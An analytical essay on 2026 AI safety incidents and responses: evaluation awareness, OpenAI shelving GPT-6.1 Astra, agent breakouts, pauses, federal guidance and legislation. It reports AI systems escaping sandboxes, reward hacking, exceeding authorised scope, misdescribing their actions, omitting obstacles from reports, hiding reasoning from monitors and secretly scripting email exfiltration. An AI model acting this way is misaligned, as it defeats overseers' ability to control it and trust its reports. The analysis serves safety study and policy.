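Escape attempts have become much rarer. In the hacking exercise, though, the newest systems did better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because they depend on an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

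### What if the system knows it is a test?

A fix can also seem to work in tests when the system has only learned to recognise them. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two OpenAI systems, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against deception and covert action before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and the researchers cautioned that the systems might have become better at noticing when they were being evaluated.

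This could account for a good part of the improvement. Suppose, using invented figures, that o3 recognised no tests before the training, and that afterwards it recognised 80% of them and behaved perfectly in those. An overall rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 2% in the tests it didn't recognise. The true improvement would be about sixfold, not the more than thirtyfold improvement measured overall. A developer would need the real recognition rates to know how well the training had worked.

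Newer systems make this harder. The newsletter Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and reports that it can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI's tests of Astra's successor, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found even more signs of this awareness.

Recognising a test can make a system look worse as well as better. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so they might be more careful with real companies. But Mythos 5 said the same thing when its surroundings were real. A system that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation is therefore safe only if it can tell whether it is in one.

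### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened its security and strengthened its alignment training. In September, it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. The system sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. OpenAI cancelled the model's October launch.

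Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the system had improved in other ways, as it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before the work was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Mythos 5, because it had weak evidence that the exercises it left out made the system lazier. If training for persistence drives boundary-breaking, it will push each new version to misbehave again, and developers will have to repeat their repairs.

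This fits Yudkowsky's warning about patches well, because a problem that OpenAI had reduced came back after one ordinary upgrade, with no leap to superintelligence. It also fits Christiano's picture of gradual training, because OpenAI built a slightly stronger system, tested it and found the fault before customers had access. OpenAI found the fault because the system misbehaved during testing, and one better at recognising tests might have passed.

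According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI said it would look for the root cause, keep the same underlying system and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. The new training could make the bad behaviour rarer even if nobody found the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In the results that Zvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

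### How to tell a removed cause from a removed symptom

A fix removes only a symptom if the system stops misbehaving in situations like those in its training but keeps the tendency that caused it. For instance, an agent that has learned not to read answer files may still pursue a high score by any route and start falsifying its records. Checking a fix therefore requires looking for misbehaviour in situations the fix didn't cover.

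If developers have found the real cause of a failure, they should be able to predict how a system will behave in kinds of work that their repairs didn't touch. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its systems differ so much in how often they try to escape. If so, repairing the faulty tasks that reward it should reduce boundary-breaking in other kinds of work, and putting the faults back should make the boundary-breaking return. The variant of Opus 4.8 that learned to reward hack and then attacked the simulated Hugging Face is evidence for the second prediction. Mythos 5.1's good record in the sandbox fits the first, but Anthropic had changed several parts of its training by then, so nobody can say which change was responsible.

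A cleaner experiment would compare two ways of fixing the same misbehaving system. Developers would penalise the bad behaviour in one copy, and retrain another from an earlier stage without the tasks that taught the behaviour. Suppose both copies ended up misbehaving in 1% of disguised tests. Developers would then train both for months on new and harder work, with no further alignment training. If the first copy's rate rose back to 15% and the second's stayed near 1%, the penalties would have reduced the behaviour without removing its cause. Nobody has published a result like this for a leading system.

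The experiment would fail on a system that saw through the disguise and was waiting for a better chance, because both copies would stay at 1%. Developers would then need evidence from inside the system. Anthropic looked for such evidence in its investigation with tools that translate a system's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed, but Anthropic warns that the tools can produce made-up explanations.

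### If takeover comes at human level

All of this matters less if the human-level account is right. In Karnofsky's story, the systems that take over are about as capable as the ones that were caught stealing earlier, and some may be copies with the same parameters. A repair would therefore not have to keep working through a large rise in intelligence. Researchers could study the system they were worried about a few copies at a time, while those copies had no chance of winning. Point 13 would be much weaker, because problems that appear only in superhuman systems would not have appeared by the time of the takeover.

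Repairs would still have to survive ordinary upgrades, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that they may not. Point 10 would also still partly apply, because a system's circumstances can change even if its abilities don't. A copy that behaves well as one of a thousand might act differently as one of 300 million, once it sees others rebelling. Researchers could test for this by showing a copy convincing staged evidence that a revolt had begun.

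## When a warning comes, do developers and governments act on it?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares expected governments to do very little after a warning. He based this on what they did after COVID-19.

Early in 2021, Soares had urged people worried about AI to treat the pandemic as a practice run by trying to get governments to restrict gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more dangerous. He thought this should be far easier than restricting AI, because governments often fund the research, few scientists would lose by a ban, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI has a huge industry behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract. By October 2022, he judged that the effort had achieved almost nothing. He reasoned that if governments couldn't restrict this research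 even after a pandemic, a shock from AI would not get them to restrict AI.

Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 is a single example and that governments can handle one problem well and an easier one badly, so there is still perhaps a 10% hope that they will act sanely on AI. Another commenter thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments have largely managed, had been harder than restricting virus research would be. But Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is discouraging because many people want AI very much. Chemical weapons, for example, had turned out to be of little use in modern war, and manufacturers had good substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

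COVID-19 was also an imperfect test, because officials who believed the virus came from animals had no special reason to restrict laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected to invest in vaccines, which would help against a virus of any origin.

The history of gain-of-function research suggests that governments do respond, but slowly and not for long. After an uproar in 2011, the United States stopped funding it in 2014, then let the moratorium lapse. A Senate bill to make the moratorium permanent stalled in 2021. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that by 2025 the American government again seemed inclined to stop paying for the research. A three-year delay would be too long for AI if systems stay dangerous but beatable for only 10 to 14 months, as some of the growth rates discussed earlier imply.

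Hubinger and Shah objected that governments were the wrong audience. They had hoped that a warning would change the behaviour of AI developers. Two other commenters put numbers on the whole chain of events. Lifland multiplied the chance of at least one warning shot, the chance that people worried about AI have a good plan ready, the chance that they have the influence to carry it out, and the chance that the plan turns a doomed world into a flourishing one:

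$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.35 \times 0.05 \approx 0.66\%.$$

If the warning were certain, Lifland's result would rise only to about 0.88%, because nearly all the difficulty is in the response. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that people would shift resources to alignment and a 70% chance that this would be enough, for a combined chance of 56%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Lifland counted only worlds that would otherwise be lost and was willing to count smaller events as warnings. Even so, comparing them shows how much the estimates depend on whether developers would change course by themselves.

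*Warning shots a theory* argues that governments don't need a disaster before they act. It points out that AI threatens politicians' own lives, unlike most of the dangers they have waited to address, and that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. However, one of Soares's commenters had used the same history to make the opposite point, noting that when scientists warned Western governments about the bomb, the governments hurried to build it.

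### How people get used to alarms

Yudkowsky and Soares expect repeated small alarms to make people less responsive. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. By the time the technology improves, the subject already seems foolish and is hard to raise again.

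They think Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but they are interested in how developers responded when chatbots began claiming to have feelings. Science fiction had treated such a claim as a momentous event for decades, yet developers mainly instructed the chatbots to stop sounding so sure. Escape attempts could become routine in the same way, with each slightly more competent than the last and none seeming like the moment to act.

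By late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive counted roughly 30 cases that four companies had disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

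The public had not become indifferent by the US midterm elections in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This counts against a fast-acting Lemoine effect, although many of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills, and four months is a short time for indifference to develop.

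### Learning the wrong lesson

People can take a weak AI system's failure seriously as a warning and still make things worse by speeding up work on stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping with a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the terrorist was the real danger, so they must hurry to build a better AI for defending against pandemics. Or they might say that the system was tricked because it was too stupid, so they should build a smarter one.

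Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which Claude had done most of the work. Anthropic asked why anyone should keep releasing such systems, and answered that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. That answer is reasonable, because defenders do need good tools, but it could justify continuing to release such systems after an attack of any size.

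People can also easily blame the particular company. In 2022, a commenter on Soares's post predicted that people would attribute an AI warning to an evil chief executive and learn nothing from it about AI in general. Explanations for the July attack included a faulty test and careless supervision at OpenAI. Both were true, but someone who looked no further would miss the similar incidents at other companies.

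A warning could also lead to useful action even if governments draw the wrong lesson from it. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if they had prepared beforehand.

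### Did the Hugging Face attack have what it takes?

The eight-part test mentioned earlier, published on LessWrong in 2026, is meant to predict which warnings will lead to effective action. Its creators favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development and conclude that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response. They tried the test on AI-assisted pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not on a break-in that AI agents carried out by themselves. The grades below apply it to the July attack and are matters of judgment.

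| Criterion | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Pass |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Probable pass; the agents were far from able to take over, but nobody knows how much time is left |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Mostly fail; nobody was hurt and the public lost no essential service |
| Sudden | The impact comes all at once | Pass for the attack, which took about two and a half days; the other disclosures trickled out over months |
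| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Uncertain; many expected AI hacking, but few expected 1,200 isolated agents to organise themselves |
| Attribution | People hold AI responsible | Pass, though some blame fell on one company and one bad test |
| Backlash | People want less AI development, not more | Partial; voters were worried, but the White House still opposed anything that might slow the industry |
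| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | Partial; draft laws and guidance existed, but no law had enough support to pass quickly |

The July agents' attack did worst at making an impression. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the controls of the pipeline itself. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and the resulting queues and panic buying led the White House to get involved. A technically more impressive attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, but it made little impression outside the security world. The July attack was closer to the Ukrainian case, because it was remarkable but most people never noticed it in their daily lives.

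The eighth criterion depends on what people prepare beforehand, so it is the easiest to improve. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on frontier AI in June, before the attack. October's federal guidance also grew out of earlier work, a July 2025 White House plan and a May 2026 workshop. On May 1, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners had issued advice on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026).

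### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work without being required to. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had stopped outside tests of its systems' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

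OpenAI paused again after a research system used a configuration error to reach the internet on September 20. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

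On October 22, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses that a review had found at OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

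Old incidents kept coming to light. On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its systems had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. These incidents happened before the pauses, so they can't show that the pauses failed.

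Another near miss happened around the time of the second restart or after it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's disclosure on November 18 that an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a fix for one danger helped create another. But OpenAI caught the problem before it did any harm and told the public within weeks, which is much better than its record in the summer.

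Some of the people building AI also asked for outside help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress. He presents it as a plea that follows the warning shots. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement between companies on how fast to progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

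OpenAI took a step towards this in November by announcing a pilot programme that gives four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental systems, training data and monitoring tools. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only systems and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

OpenAI paused twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so Hindustan Times is slightly unfair when it complains that AI companies keep calling for a slower pace and never follow through. But OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack and GPT-6.2 in November, and the cancellation seems to have delayed it by about a month. No company made the kind of commitment that Amodei's essay was about, which is to slow down as long as its rivals do too.

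### What governments did

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on September 29. It relies on measures such as internal and external auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord did not rule out later regulation, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

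Congress discussed stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe systems. It would also override state AI laws, which could remove some existing protections. A day later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is what *Preparing for a warning shot* predicts, since an incident lets politicians respond to a failure that has already happened rather than a possible one. But in early December, AP was still describing federal limits as something for the next Congress.

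The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat, the bill's supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

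The most detailed official response came on October 16, when NIST (the federal standards agency), the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition leaves out actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, even if the damage is the same. The agencies also define a near miss, which people can learn from without anyone getting hurt.

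The agencies ask companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists further steps, such as planting decoys that reveal when an agent has got somewhere it shouldn't, and checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. A proper check before restarting might have helped on July 7, when OpenAI resumed its tests and agents found a new way to the internet within 48 hours. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before training resumes. That would have helped less in July, because OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the agents' message board.

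All ten practices are voluntary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that they create no new legal duty to report, and TechRadar's contributor complains that they offer little to the outside organisations that agents break into. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans for further work, which are also for guidance.

The binding measures came from states. New York finalised its RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier AI, by April 2026, so the July attack can't have caused it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's existing unfair competition law. He claims that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026) and wants a court to order changes to its testing.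 OpenAI denies systematic negligence and says the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

| Response in 2026 | Binding? | How long it lasted | Similar incidents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | Yes, on September 20 |
| Anthropic's August pause | No | Several weeks | More came to light, including one from July |
| Amodei's essay (September 12) and the employees' statement | No | No fixed term | Yes, on September 20 for the essay |
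| OpenAI's second pause, from about September 20 | No | 11 days | A near miss, disclosed November 18 |
| White House accord, September 29 | No | No fixed term | A near miss, disclosed November 18 |
| Federal guidance, October 16 | No | No fixed term | Unclear, because the near miss has no exact date |
| California's lawsuit, November 16 | Only if a court orders changes | Undecided | Too early to tell |
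| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Too early to tell |

### Was Soares right?

The record on federal law so far fits his prediction. Nearly five months after the attack, the United States had no new binding federal limit on training or testing frontier AI, and no realistic chance of one before 2027. The measures governments adopted quickly were those that cost the industry least, which also fits Sandberg's pattern.

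The response was still more than "approximately nothing." The July attack killed nobody, yet it contributed to federal guidance, a major lawsuit and serious bills from both parties. A pandemic that killed millions led to little more action on virus research within a similar time. The attack may have had this much effect partly because AI was already a political issue, with advocates and draft laws in place. A deadlier incident might produce a much stronger response, but the events of 2026 don't test that.

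Hubinger and Shah were right to look at developers, who acted first and made a real sacrifice, though they gave up very little time. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 of the 137 days between July 20, when it learned that its agents were responsible, and December 4. Each pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and its competitors could carry on. Even if every leading company had stopped completely for those 25 days, people would have gained 25 days of warning time, while a law or treaty might take years.

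### What a late response costs

Under the human-level account, developers and governments could respond weakly in 2026 and still have later chances to do better. If agents break into more companies next year, people will probably still be able to shut them down, and each incident will give lawmakers another reason to act. The evidence should also get clearer as the incidents get worse.

Acting on a warning will cost more as AI systems do more of a country's work. Suppose they do work worth 1% of its output. Switching them all off for a month would cost about 0.08% of a year's output, which a government could accept as a precaution. If they did 30% of the work, the same month would cost 2.5%, even if hospitals and power companies still had people who knew how to manage without them. AP reports that Trump already regards AI as an engine of the American stock market. An incident that would easily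 justify a shutdown today might therefore lead only to an investigation if it happened in five years, when a shutdown would cost more and the systems would be more dangerous.

Under the superhuman account, a response helps only if it comes before the final system, so governments would have to act on the failures of weaker systems, the warnings people find easiest to dismiss. Companies usually pause after an incident, repair the leak and start again, but this would fail the first time a run caused something that could not be repaired. The federal advice that leaders weigh the risks before starting a run, as well as after something goes wrong, comes closest to what this account requires, but it leaves the decision to the company that wants to start the run.
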